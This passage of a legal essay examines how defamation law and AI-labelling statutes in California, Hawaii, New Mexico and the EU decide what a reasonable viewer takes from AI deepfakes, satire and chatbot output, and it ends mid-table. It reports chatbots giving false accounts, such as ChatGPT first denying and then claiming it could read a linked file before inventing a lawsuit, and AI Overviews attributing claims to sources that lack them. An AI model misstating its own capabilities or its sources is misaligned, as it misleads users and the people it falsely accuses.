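The same loss can occur when a court interprets a fake. Suppose the image is crude enough that a careful viewer would recognize it as fake, but a fifth of the woman's schoolmates believe it. A judge who asks only how they ought to have understood the picture will find no statement of fact, even though the woman still has to attend class with people who believe it. Lidsky's argument doesn't require that result, because she defends the rational audience for the sake of self-government, and a fake nude of a classmate contributes nothing to that.

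### Insiders, a deadpan video and children

Three invented cases show where the views come apart.

The president of a birdwatching club is known for refusing to report any rare bird he hasn't photographed. On the club's page, a member posts a generated clip in which the president admits to inventing his best sightings. Every member laughs, but a stranger would take it as a confession. Even a perfectly rational stranger who knew nothing about the president should probably believe the clip, so making the viewer more rational doesn't help. Viewers need to know the president's reputation to get the joke, so a court using the normative standard first has to decide whose knowledge to give its viewer. The D.C. Circuit gave its reader the knowledge that followers of *Esquire*'s blog had. Han reaches the same result more directly, since the targeted audience is the club, and its members predictably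 laugh.

If the clip leaves the club, Han asks whether the member could have foreseen that, which is more likely on a public page than in a private chat. Insiders can also be the ones who take a statement badly. Ross notes that a false accusation of communism is still profoundly damaging in some Vietnamese refugee communities, although it might mean little elsewhere in the United States. A court that considered only the general public would miss that injury.

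The deadpan video is a harder case. Suppose a satirical account posts a generated clip in which a council leader explains, in a flat voice, that she moved a new road because it would have passed her brother's house. Of the 10,000 residents who watch it, 4,000 believe it. Under the normative standard, a judge looks for cues such as the account's name and its earlier posts. If a careful viewer would have noticed them, the claim fails, and the 6,000 residents who recognized the satire help show that it was recognizable. But Lidsky justifies ignoring misreadings by "idiosyncratic or unsophisticated" members of the audience, and 40 percent of viewers are hardly idiosyncratic, so the judge would have to call 4,000 ordinary residents unreasonable.

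Han would count the 4,000 if the maker could have foreseen roughly that number, and then weigh the damage to the council leader against the value of mocking politicians. A court might still protect the clip. The maker, however, could not have known the figure in advance. An experienced comedian can guess that some viewers will miss a joke, but not whether 10 or 40 percent will. Comedians worried about a lawsuit would choose sillier premises, and deadpan would be one of the first styles to disappear.

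Suppose a generated clip shows a familiar children's presenter saying that goldfish enjoy an afternoon out of the water. Parents find it funny, but some seven-year-olds take their goldfish out of the bowl. Lidsky's premises don't apply to seven-year-olds, who don't vote and whose consent doesn't make a government legitimate. Courts can adapt the normative standard by considering a reasonable child, as the Supreme Court did when it used a high school student as its reasonable observer in a school prayer case. But a judge needs facts about children to know what a reasonable child would understand, so even this version of the standard is partly descriptive.

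For Han, the clip is an easy case if its maker aimed it at children. If he posted it for adults and a few children came across it, he could still have foreseen the harm. But requiring every joke to be understandable to a seven-year-old would be the dumbing down that Lidsky fears, so "foreseeable" has to mean reasonably likely, not merely possible.

The standard complaint against the descriptive approach, that it lets the least careful reader set the limits of speech, therefore fits the 1944 advertising rule that protected the credulous much better than it fits Han. A subtler worry is that people who dislike a satirist have a reason to say he fooled them, just as some survey respondents endorse claims that suit their party. Counting reported confusion gives them some influence over what he may publish.

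Critics of the normative approach object that it leaves real harm without a remedy. Lidsky would answer that this must be accepted to keep officials from policing public debate. That answer is persuasive when the injured person is a council leader, who holds power and can call a press conference, but much less so when the injured person is a private individual whose humiliation contributes nothing to public debate.

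### A tolerated error rate or a foreseeable audience

One possible compromise is to let satirists mislead up to a fixed share of their audience, say 15 percent. The council leader clip, which fooled 40 percent of its 10,000 viewers, would fail. But if its maker also showed it to 30,000 devoted fans, of whom 2 percent believed it, the clip would have fooled 4,600 of 40,000 viewers, or 11.5 percent, and would pass despite misleading 600 more people. Under a limit on the number of people misled, clips could fail just for being popular.

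A single percentage threshold also doesn't account for how serious the mistake is. Misleading five percent of the audience may be tolerable for a spoof about parking charges but not for a false accusation of rape. Lidsky makes a related point about trade mark law, where one court had to decide whether 7.6 percent was an "appreciable" number of confused buyers.

In a 2007 case about political advertisements, Chief Justice Roberts objected to measuring real effects mainly because it would lead to a "burdensome, expert-driven inquiry" that would deter speakers. AI simulations of lay judgment may reduce that burden. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) finds them a meaningful proxy for real people's views of what is reasonable. But even if simulations made it easy to estimate how many viewers would miss a joke, a judge would still have to decide how many are too many.

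A better compromise is to fix the audience instead of the rate. A court would ask how a reasonably attentive member of the publisher's foreseeable audience would understand this particular copy. Who is in that audience, what they know and what they can notice would be questions of fact, while the judge would decide how much attention to demand of them. The birdwatchers' joke would then be safe on their own page, and a clip aimed at children would have to make sense to children. For the deadpan video, the judge could expect viewers to look at the account's name but not to spot flaws in the picture, which viewers often miss.

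The reasonable-audience question applies to each copy separately, so Kohls's titled video and Musk's untitled one can get different answers. Ross describes the same difference for pornographic deepfakes. A clear label generally defeats a defamation claim against the creator, but a friend who uploads the video without the label may turn an admitted fake into a defamatory statement of fact.

The weak point of a standard based on the publisher's expected audience is that it's unclear how far that audience extends. American defamation law can already hold someone responsible for harm from repetition that was "reasonably to be expected", and almost any repost on a public platform is. Read broadly, that rule would include everyone on the internet in a satirist's audience. A court could limit the rule to copies that circulate as he published them, with his title and label, and treat anyone who removes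 those as the publisher of something new.

Error rates would still be useful evidence. If a survey showed that 40 percent of the expected audience had believed a clip, a judge could still rule for its maker, but would have to explain what those viewers should have noticed and whether they could have noticed it.

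## Disclaimers as a defence for chatbots and deepfakes

Satirists usually leave readers to work out that a piece is not literal, whereas companies that run chatbots warn every user that the answers may be wrong. When somebody sues over a false answer, the company argues that no reasonable reader would have taken it as fact after such a warning. The same argument protects parody, although the chatbot's answer was not meant as a joke. If the argument succeeds, readers are responsible for checking the answer, and a person it falsely accuses has no claim against the company. A Georgia court accepted the argument in 2025, in a case whose facts were unusually favourable to the company.

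### The journalist and the invented lawsuit

Mark Walters hosts two nationally syndicated American radio programs about gun rights. On 3 May 2023 his friend Frederick Riehl, editor of the gun-rights news site AmmoLand.com, used ChatGPT to summarize a real legal complaint. The Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group on whose board Riehl sat, had just filed it against Washington State's attorney general. Riehl already had the complaint and a press release about the suit.

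OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) reconstructs the exchange from the logs. Riehl pasted in sections of the complaint and got an accurate summary. He then opened a new conversation and entered only the document's web address. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not read documents. He entered the address again and got a summary anyway, about a foundation treasurer accused of embezzlement. When he asked once more whether it could read the file, it said yes, and its new summary named Walters as the defendant. Further prompts produced text from a complaint against Walters that does not exist.

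Riehl had twice accepted terms of use that warned of incorrect output about real people and advised users to check it. A line under the text box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". When he asked for news reports, the reply gave a knowledge cutoff of September 2021, long before the lawsuit. He looked up the case number and found it belonged to another case. Then he called the foundation's head, Alan Gottlieb, who told him the story was invented. Riehl never published it.

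### Why OpenAI won

Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial in May 2025. She gave three grounds, each sufficient on its own, according to *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb.

Judge Cason held that the output had no defamatory meaning. She applied the test from the Miss Wyoming case, which Georgia uses, to a reasonable reader "in Riehl's position". That reader had the real complaint, had seen the warnings, and knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes made things up. She also found that Riehl himself had not believed the accusation.

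Judge Cason held that Walters had not shown fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's place would have done, and he did not rebut the company's expert on reducing errors. Walters argued that it was negligent to release a product known to invent facts. She replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. She also treated Walters as a public figure, so he had to prove actual malice, which required evidence that someone at OpenAI knew this particular output was probably false.

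Finally, Walters had testified that the output did him no harm, and he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

The defamation case against OpenAI would have failed on fault or damages anyway, so its ruling on meaning is a weak guide to later cases. In his blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, law professor Eric Goldman calls the suit terrible and finds only limited lessons in it. He adds that if OpenAI's disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, lawsuits of this kind are finished.

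The finding about Riehl's belief is also less secure than it appears. *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025) quotes Riehl's testimony that the text was "very convincing" and that he was "clearly suspecting" his friend. Riehl said he had discounted the message that ChatGPT lacked internet access because its later answers implied otherwise. OpenAI responded that he had at most suspected some other lawsuit, which no reasonable user would have done. Judge Cason, like the D.C. Circuit in *Farah*, allowed the reader time to reflect, and after about ninety minutes Riehl knew the story was false.

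But his reflection consisted of research. According to the order, a reasonable user would not have believed the output "without attempting to verify it". Recognizing a parody takes no such research. Readers knew without checking that Miss Wyoming could not make men levitate. Someone who has to check an accusation is treating it as a possible fact, and the court in effect made the user responsible for checking.

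### A reader who sees only the copied answer

Suppose Riehl had pasted the paragraph about Walters into an email to a foundation donor. The donor would not have seen the disclaimer under the text box, the message about internet access or the cutoff date, and would have had no copy of the real complaint. He might not have known that a chatbot wrote the paragraph. Almost none of the court's reasons for finding no defamatory meaning would have applied to him.

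Something close to this happened. According to Walters's brief, Riehl asked his business partner, Brian Johnson, what to do about the accusations. Johnson agreed that they could be true and suggested asking Gottlieb. Johnson, who was one step removed from the chatbot conversation, treated the story as a lead.

OpenAI might still win a suit over the email, because the court's reasoning on fault doesn't depend on who read the text. The person who copied it would be easier to sue. *Defamation in the AI Era*, a memorandum by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, notes that the log would show what he asked, the reply and what he did next. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) defends this result because it encourages companies to warn users and reduce errors, and journalists to verify.

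That works for a journalist who publishes, but less well when readers act on a false answer privately, for instance by cancelling an order. Those readers publish nothing, so the injured person can only sue the company behind the chatbot.

### General and specific disclaimers

A *general disclaimer*, such as the one in OpenAI's terms of use or the line under the chat box, covers everything a system produces. A *specific disclaimer* applies to a particular statement. Walters's lawyer argued that OpenAI had offered only general disclaimers, and compared the company to a neighborhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not, but". The precedents OpenAI cited mostly involved hedges within the statement itself, such as a prediction that an audit "should prove" fraud.

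Suppose a chatbot is right in 95 of every 100 accusations it makes about people, and the same warning appears under all of them. Even a reader who takes the warning seriously should still think each accusation 95 percent likely to be true. The warning can't help her find the five false ones, because it also appears under the true ones. To help, it would have to appear more often beside false accusations than beside true ones.

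Riehl did get warnings of that kind. The messages about internet access and the knowledge cutoff were directly relevant to whether ChatGPT could know anything about this lawsuit, though a later answer contradicted the one about internet access. *Walters* is most persuasive if it rests on those messages. On that reading, the decision does little to protect companies whose current chatbots search the web and cite sources.

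A general disclaimer also protects the reader less as the product improves, because she has more reason to believe each answer. The media-law blog Inforrm similarly wrote in July 2026 that the assumption in *Walters* may become harder to sustain as people trust AI more.

Character.AI, an app in which users talk with invented characters, has used the notice "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!" OpenAI's notice warns that some answers may be wrong but still presents the rest as factual. Character.AI's marks every line as fiction rather than assertion, as the word "novel" does on a book's cover. This suits a role-play app better, but the notice is also general and often untrue, since a character playing a historian will get many dates right.

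In *Smith v. Stewart* (2008), which Walters's lawyer relied on, the Georgia Court of Appeals held, as in the Miss Wyoming case, that calling a work fiction does not by itself defeat a libel claim. Under that rule, a fiction notice alone would not defeat a claim if a chatbot character suddenly accused a user's real teacher of theft.

What a chatbot's characters say can also contradict the notice. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her fourteen-year-old son, who had talked with its characters for months, died by suicide. She alleged that characters had posed as real people, including a therapist. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including one for deceptive trade practices. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case will not establish whether the notice was enough. In any event, a teenager's position would differ greatly from Riehl's.

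### When customers acted on the answer

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar installer, sued Google in March 2025 over AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google places above search results. Some stated that Minnesota's attorney general was suing Wolf River over deceptive sales practices, though the state had never sued it. The summaries cited sources, but according to the complaint, none of those sources contained the claim.

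The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes the complaint's account of a customer who ended a $150,000 contract even though the plaintiff's chief executive had assured him that the story was false. The plaintiff put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its damages at $110 million to $210 million. It appears not to be a public figure, so it would probably need to prove only negligence.

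This is nearly the reverse of *Walters*. Many people could see the statement, the citations made it look reliable, and someone acted on it. That customer need not have been certain it was true, because a one-in-five chance that the installer cheats people is reason enough for someone about to spend $150,000 to back out. The company may therefore still lose the sale even if a warning lowers the customer's belief from 95 percent to 20 percent.

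No judge has yet decided how a reasonable reader would understand those summaries. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court. Quinn Emanuel's memorandum from later that year described the case as still pre-trial.

Google made the disclaimer argument in another case, brought by James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*. Keene alleges that AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murder. According to Mealey's (2026), a legal news service, Google told the court in January that ordinary users would not believe its overviews conveyed facts, given the disclaimers. That argument is awkward for Google, which puts the overviews at the top of its search results. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports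 that an Illinois judge let part of the case go ahead in September and that Keene filed an amended complaint in October. The complaint alleges that one overview attributed the life sentence to Wikipedia, although the Wikipedia article did not mention one.

In Delaware, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google because its chatbots falsely accused him of sexual assault, among other things. Google argued that its tools warned users of possible errors and that Starbuck had identified nobody who relied on them. Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case in July 2026, but she left the novel questions about AI for later, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately biased its model against him, which he says he learned from the chatbot. Adams would not rule out,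 before any evidence, that the chatbot could understand its own programming. If a judge can't yet dismiss what a chatbot says about itself, it seems harsh to call a customer unreasonable for believing what a chatbot says about a solar company.

The fullest rejection of the disclaimer defence comes from Germany. In January 2026, Google searches combining a Munich publisher's name with the German word for "fraud scheme" produced AI overviews describing subscription traps and invoices for services nobody had ordered. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that Google pointed to the AI label and the source links, which let users check the claims. In May, Munich's regional court granted a preliminary injunction, holding that an overview presents itself as a complete answer, so a casual "front-page reader" has no reason to open the links. Some of the claims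 appeared in none of the linked pages, so nobody would be responsible for them if Google were not.

Unlike the House of Lords in the *Neighbours* case, the Munich judges held Google responsible for what readers understand when they read only the headline. Their order is provisional, and *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that the company is contesting it. German courts don't hold Google liable for every disputed overview. In 2025 a Frankfurt court rejected a complaint by plastic surgeons because it found the summary accurate when read in full.

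Whether a company has been told that a statement is false may matter more than the wording of any disclaimer. The Munich publishers had complained to Google before a further search returned much the same text, and Keene alleges something similar. A complaint gives the company the specific knowledge that Judge Cason found missing in *Walters*. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers caution that courts normally judge fault at the time of publication, but a chatbot that repeats an accusation after a complaint is arguably publishing it again.

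### Sexual images that viewers know are fake

In January 2026 a woman filed a class action against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that its chatbot Grok had made sexualized images of her from photographs she had posted on X. She claims the images were defamatory because they gave the false impression that she and other class members had been "actually photographed in a revealing or sexualized manner". The case was in its earliest stages when Quinn Emanuel described it in a memorandum.

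That theory works for viewers who see a realistic image by itself, but anyone who saw Grok produce the image knows it isn't a photograph. A class action would group many images with different audiences, so the court may have to ask what each audience knew.

George (2024), in *Defamation in the time of Deepfakes* (Columbia Journal of Gender and Law), argues that a sexual deepfake is a false statement of fact even when its maker labels it fake. Viewers then know how the image was made, but what it conveys about the woman stays the same, because it looks exactly like a record of her body and private life. She can't disown the picture as she might disown a rumor, and it is too realistic to be parody or commentary.

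Her argument also covers actual malice, which depends on what the publisher knew rather than what he intended. A man who generates a nude image of a classmate knows that she never posed for it, and the label he offers as a defence helps prove that he knew. OpenAI, by contrast, knew only that some of its output would be wrong.

George's examples show how serious the injury is. In 2018 the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub discovered a pornographic deepfake of herself that people shared tens of thousands of times. Strangers messaged her to ask her rates for sex, and she went to hospital with anxiety and palpitations. Another woman lost her job after her employer saw a fake video of her. But neither account establishes that the people responsible knew the video was fake. Some of Ayyub's harassers may have believed it was real, and others may not have cared.

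Defamation requires a false statement of fact, and whether George's argument meets that requirement depends on which fact the viewer takes from the image. If the fact is that the woman posed, a clear label defeats the claim, as Ross accepts for the person who adds the label. If the fact is that her body looks like this, a viewer who understands the software knows that the image is a guess. The image may still suggest something about her conduct, as the spliced Pauline Hanson song could suggest something about Hanson's.

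George has a stronger argument when the label reads only "AI-generated", because those words don't rule out that the image re-creates something that happened. A label stating that the woman never posed and that nothing like this took place would leave no factual claim for a reasonable viewer to believe. She could still be humiliated, and experiments on continued influence may show that people think less of her anyway. That would be evidence of harm, but defamation law also requires a false statement.

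If humiliation were enough, Jerry Falwell's libel claim against *Hustler* would have succeeded. George limits her theory to photographically realistic depictions that claim to reveal someone's sex life, which would exclude both the magazine's crude advertisement and a realistic campaign parody like Kohls's. But these limits work by identifying an especially serious injury, and a law aimed at that injury would fit better than one that depends on what viewers believed.

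Falwell's case leaves some room for such a law, since its rule on emotional distress covers public figures and most women now shown in these images are private individuals. Minnesota went further in May 2026, when legislators voted by a combined 197 to 1 to ban AI "nudification", the use of software to undress people in pictures. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that the judge found the state had an interest in curbing the generation of such images, which xAI did not dispute. That interest does not depend on anyone mistaking the images for photographs.

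## Laws that require labels on AI-made media

In a defamation case, a label helps the person who chose to add it. Since 2024, several legislatures have required labels on realistic AI-made media, even when it harms nobody's reputation. California and Hawaii included a reasonable-viewer test in their definitions of what needs a label, and federal judges held both laws unconstitutional. The European Union's rule, which has applied since 2 August 2026, defines the audience differently and requires less of satirists but doesn't exempt them.

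### What California and Hawaii required

Governor Newsom signed California's AB 2839 in September 2024, less than two months after he said that a video like Kohls's should be illegal. As the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California later summarized it, the law covered election-related audio and video that someone had deliberately created or altered digitally so that it would "falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". It applied when the material showed a candidate saying or doing something she hadn't, and was reasonably likely to harm her reputation or her chances of winning. It also covered fakes about election officials, ballots and voting machines that were likely to undermine confidence in a result. Anyone who received the material could sue for damages, even if the defendant had only republished it.

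A satirist could avoid liability by adding the notice "This video has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". The notice had to stay up for the whole video, in letters at least as large as the largest other text on the screen. If the largest text were the slogan "Harris for President", running the full width of a widescreen picture, the notice would fill more than half of the picture. The slogan has 20 characters, counting spaces, and the notice has 64, so at the same size the notice would take four lines.

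Hawaii's Act 191, also from 2024, carried criminal penalties. Judge Shanlyn Park set out its terms in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). From February of each election year until the general election, the law banned distributing digitally made election messages that showed somebody doing or saying something that never happened. The ban applied only if the message "would cause a reasonable viewer or listener to believe" the scene was real and the distributor recklessly disregarded the risk of hurting a candidate or changing how people voted.

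A first offence was a petty misdemeanor, and a second within five years was a misdemeanor. Distribution intended to cause violence or bodily harm was a felony. The people depicted and organizations representing voters likely to be deceived could also sue for damages.

Hawaii's Act 191 had no exception for satire, but it protected any distributor who included a notice telling viewers that someone had manipulated the media and that the speech or conduct shown did not occur. The rule on the notice's letter size and duration was the same as California's, and anyone who had edited an existing clip also had to cite the original.

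### Why the California law failed

In his order of 29 August 2025, Judge Mendez applied strict scrutiny, the hardest test American courts use for laws that restrict speech. It requires the state to have a compelling reason for the law and to use the least restrictive means. He applied it because AB 2839 singled out speech by topic, viewpoint and speaker. The law prohibited fakes that hurt a candidate but allowed flattering ones, and it set easier rules for broadcasters than for Kohls.

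California compared AB 2839 to the rules against defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment permits. Judge Mendez thought the law went well beyond both. Fraud requires a victim who relied on the lie, and only the person harmed can sue for defamation, but AB 2839 let strangers sue over harm that was only likely.

The judge accepted that protecting elections from deepfakes is a compelling interest, and mentioned the Biden robocall, but he ruled against the law because California had not shown that less restrictive alternatives would fail. He suggested that the state could have banned only falsehoods about when, where and how to vote, let only candidates who had suffered actual harm sue, or paid for public education. He also cited expert evidence that X's community notes and its chatbot Grok already flag misinformation on a large scale. The Harris case is weak evidence for community notes,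 since Musk's post still had no note when the Associated Press reported on it.

Judge Mendez also found AB 2839 too vague. Whether a fake "harms" a candidate depends on who sees it. A satirical clip in which a candidate promises open borders, for example, might please her base and offend everyone else. When he asked the state's lawyer whether the law covered the Harris video, the lawyer took no position.

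### Viewers who make mistakes and must protect themselves

Judge Mendez rejected California's argument that the law's definition excluded Kohls's work because parody doesn't purport to be an authentic record. Ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' parodies for real, and cloned voices made the mock advertisements for Harris, Newsom and Elizabeth Warren falsely appear authentic, so the law applied to them. Each side's interests were the reverse of what they would have been in a libel case, since it helped the satirists to show that their jokes had fooled people and helped the state to insist that the jokes were obvious.

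Judge Mendez moved from "ordinary people" to the statute's "reasonable person" without explanation. The Supreme Court of Texas would not have accepted his reasoning, because it refused to infer anything about the reasonable reader from real readers' mistakes. Mendez also read the definition broadly, holding that content need only appear authentic "in some respect", whether or not it fools anybody. A convincing voice would therefore meet the definition even if the words were absurd.

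He took viewers' mistakes into account when he decided what the law covered, but he ended by quoting the line that every person must be "his own watchman for truth", which left viewers to guard against those mistakes themselves.

The two positions are compatible. Justice Robert Jackson wrote the line in a 1945 case about a union leader, reasoning that the country's founders "did not trust any government to separate the true from the false". A judge can believe that viewers make many mistakes and still think officials would make worse ones, which is close to Lidsky's argument for the rational audience.

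The finding about less restrictive means is the problem, because it does depend on how viewers behave. Notes, fact-checks and education protect only the people they reach and persuade. Judge Mendez found only that California, which had the burden of proof, had not shown that these measures fail to protect most viewers.

### The notice that would "kill the joke"

Judge Mendez wrote that "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke". The phrase covers objections to both the disclaimer's size and its timing.

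The judge objected to the size of the required notice, repeating his 2024 finding that it would often fill the screen, which would make the videos impossible. He also relied on an appeals court decision that rejected a health warning taking up 20 percent of the space in San Francisco drinks advertisements.

The timing objection is that a notice at the start removes the moment of belief that *The Onion* argued parody depends on. The Babylon Bee's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened a later case in New Mexico, likewise argues that a compulsory notice "spoils the joke as it begins".

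This objection is weaker than the one about label size. Kohls put the word PARODY in his video's title, where people could read it before pressing play, and the Bee describes itself as fake news in its tagline. Both evidently think a joke can still work with a label beside it. They object to a notice inside the picture, in words chosen by the state. But a repost can leave out the title or tagline. Labels inside the video are the most likely to survive copying, and they also do the most damage to the comedy.

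California asked Judge Mendez to remove only the size rule and keep the rest of the satire provision. He refused because, without the law's other provisions, California would have required labels on satire but not on humorless fakes meant to deceive, which are arguably more harmful. A law requiring labels on every deceptive fake would avoid that criticism, but it would still face strict scrutiny because it would compel political speech.

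His injunction stops California from enforcing AB 2839 only against the three plaintiffs: Kohls, the Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert.

### Hawaii's law and the images of its governor

Judge Park ruled on 30 January 2026, three days before Act 191 was due to take effect again for that year's elections. She adopted most of Judge Mendez's reasoning, including the sentence about killing the joke. Her injunction is not limited to protecting the plaintiffs.

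Hawaii had argued that a reasonable viewer could not, by definition, take self-described satire as true. Judge Park answered that people had mistaken the Bee's stories for real news, that fact-checkers had examined them, and that some of its headlines had later come true. The other plaintiff, Dawn O'Brien, wanted to post AI-generated pictures of Governor Josh Green holding signs, one that read "Free speech is cancelled" and another calling for labels on satire. Judge Park thought that pictures that looked so much like the governor would "easily" meet the law's definition.

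The D.C. Circuit, which found it inconceivable that Joseph Farah would pulp his own book, would probably have started with the signs, because governors don't announce the end of free speech on a placard. Judge Park discussed how realistic the governor looked but not how plausible his message was. However, at that stage she had to decide only whether the law "arguably" covered the plaintiffs' plans, which is enough for a speaker to challenge a law before anyone enforces it. Her order is therefore weak evidence of how a court would apply the reasonable-viewer test to a particular image.

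Judge Park's reasoning on alternatives has more factual support than Judge Mendez's. Hawaii's own expert agreed that people with better media literacy are more likely to spot political deepfakes, and his main reservation was that teaching it would cost more than a ban. Judge Park replied that a state may not sacrifice speech for efficiency. She also noted the law's breadth, since Hawaii's lawyers conceded that it covered a private message seen by one person.

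### An appeal about another law, and New Mexico's version

California's September 2025 appeal to the Ninth Circuit (No. 25-6138) concerns a companion law, AB 2655. *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026) explains that the law required large platforms to remove deceptive election deepfakes that users reported. The district court had held that Section 230, the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for users' posts, overrides AB 2655. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute reports that the plaintiffs also challenge the law on First Amendment grounds in their March 2026 brief.

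AB 2655 takes its reasonable-person definition from AB 2839, so the appeal could lead to a ruling on that definition. If the court decides the case on Section 230, it would not need to rule on the definition.

New Mexico's HB 182, in force since May 2024, has no reasonable-viewer test. According to The Babylon Bee, it requires a notice on any AI-made image, audio or video that shows somebody doing or saying something they didn't, if the person hasn't consented and the communication refers to a candidate or ballot question. The rule applies all year. The notice must state that the item "has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence" and stay on screen throughout a video. In audio, a speaker must read it at the beginning, at the end and at least every two minutes. Fines are up to $1,000 per violation, with a maximum of $20,000.

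The Bee sued on 11 August 2026, a week after it posted a mock travel advertisement for the state. In the video, an AI-generated version of David Thomson, a state supreme court justice on the November ballot, rules against the First and Second Amendments and "any other amendment that lets people do things".

Because the law has no reasonable-viewer test, officials don't have to decide who would be fooled, but it also covers AI-made pictures that nobody could believe. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, concluded in July 2025 that applying the notice rule to satire was probably unconstitutional. The same statute contains a separate offence, limited to the 90 days before an election, for people who knowingly distribute such fakes and intend to mislead voters (Washington Times, 2026). That offence exempts satire and depends on what the distributor knew and intended, so it is much closer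 to fraud than the notice rule is. Alliance Defending Freedom, which represents the Bee, lists *The Babylon Bee v. Castillo* as active on its case page.

### The European definition of a deepfake

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires *deployers* to disclose that a deepfake is artificial if they used an AI system to make or alter it. Deployers are people and organizations that use an AI system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. The companies that supply the systems have a separate duty to add machine-readable marking. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, notes that systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though small companies face the lower amount.

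The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video that resembles existing subjects and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) break this into four criteria, all of which must be met:

1. The content must closely resemble its subject, though it need not be identical.
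2. The subject must exist. The Commission reads this loosely, to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic invented person counts but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not.
3. The subject must be a person, object, place, entity or event, which excludes very little.
4. The content must falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful.

The Commission uses "authenticity" to refer to where content came from, such as whether a real person spoke the words, and "truthfulness" to refer to whether what it conveys is correct. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. The Commission approved the text on 20 July 2026 and left formal adoption until translations were ready (European Commission, 2026).

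Content can count as a deepfake even if the deployer doesn't intend to deceive anyone. The Commission calls the assessment objective, and it depends on the content as a whole, where the deployer presents it and what the foreseeable audience expects. If that audience doesn't expect authenticity, the content may not be a deepfake. For example, cinema audiences don't expect the background scenery in a film to be real.

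The Commission also rejects the average person as the standard for deepfakes, although Article 50(1) uses a similar one for chatbots. They must identify themselves as AI unless this is already obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", the consumer from the German egg case. For deepfakes, the deployer must instead consider the different kinds of people who may foreseeably see the content, including children, elderly people and people who know little about AI. Content that would falsely appear authentic to those viewers may count as a deepfake. The clip of a children's presenter recommending that goldfish leave the water probably would, even if every parent recognized it as a joke.

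This comes close to the 1944 American rule that protected the credulous, which few satirists could have met, but the consequence is much milder. A satirist who might mislead credulous people only has to add a label, whereas an advertiser who misled them had to stop. A legislature can reasonably protect more people when doing so burdens the speaker less.

Deployers also need not consider third parties who spread the content beyond its foreseeable audience. For example, someone who shows a deepfake only on a subscribers' page can judge it by what subscribers will understand.

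### To whom satire must be evident

A lighter duty applies when a deepfake is part of an "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work. The deployer must still disclose the deepfake, but in a way that doesn't hamper the display or enjoyment of the work. The Commission's example of satire is an altered image that places a politician in a scene clearly meant to mock his decisions.

According to the guidelines, the satire has to be evident to the people exposed to it, so the maker's intention is not enough. The relevant cues, similar to those in the defamation cases, are irony or exaggeration, a setting associated with comedy, and what the audience expects. The Commission wants a strict reading, under which content that might be unclear to its audience doesn't qualify, and the informative side prevails when a work is both informative and creative.

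Taken literally, this leaves the lighter duty with almost nothing to cover. A deepfake has to appear authentic or truthful to somebody, but the satire is not evident to anyone who takes the clip as real. If everybody recognizes the satire, it is hard to see how the clip is a deepfake.

The Commission's distinction between authenticity and truthfulness offers a solution. A viewer may know that Harris never recorded a mock advertisement and still think that a human impressionist supplied the voice. He would recognize the clip as satire but be misled about how it was made. On this reading, the lighter duty covers works that viewers recognize as fiction but may not recognize as AI-generated. It would not cover deadpan satire, such as the invented council leader clip, which needs the full label because some viewers would believe the story.

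The EU's lighter duty only partly answers the complaint that labels spoil the joke. Disclosure still has to be clear, and viewers must normally get it no later than their first exposure to the content, which is when a parodist least wants it. A small icon in a corner does less harm than four lines of large capitals, but viewers still learn from it that the content is artificial. Judge Mendez presumed that speakers know best how to present their work, whereas the EU's legislators accepted a small loss to the comedy so that everyone else would be informed.

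### The Code of Practice and what an icon tells viewers

The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code on 10 June 2026 with practical steps for meeting these duties. Independent experts wrote the code, according to Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Companies that sign a code the Commission has judged adequate can cite it as evidence of compliance. Other companies have to show compliance in their own way, for instance by comparing their measures with the code's, and can expect more questions from regulators.

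The first draft, published in December 2025, proposed a common European icon, with a two-letter abbreviation such as AI, KI or IA as a stopgap. An icon is small, works across languages and suits the lighter duty well. But two letters can tell viewers only how someone made a clip. The American laws differ on this point too:

| Law | Whose impression counts | What the notice tells viewers | Status |
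|---|---|---|---|
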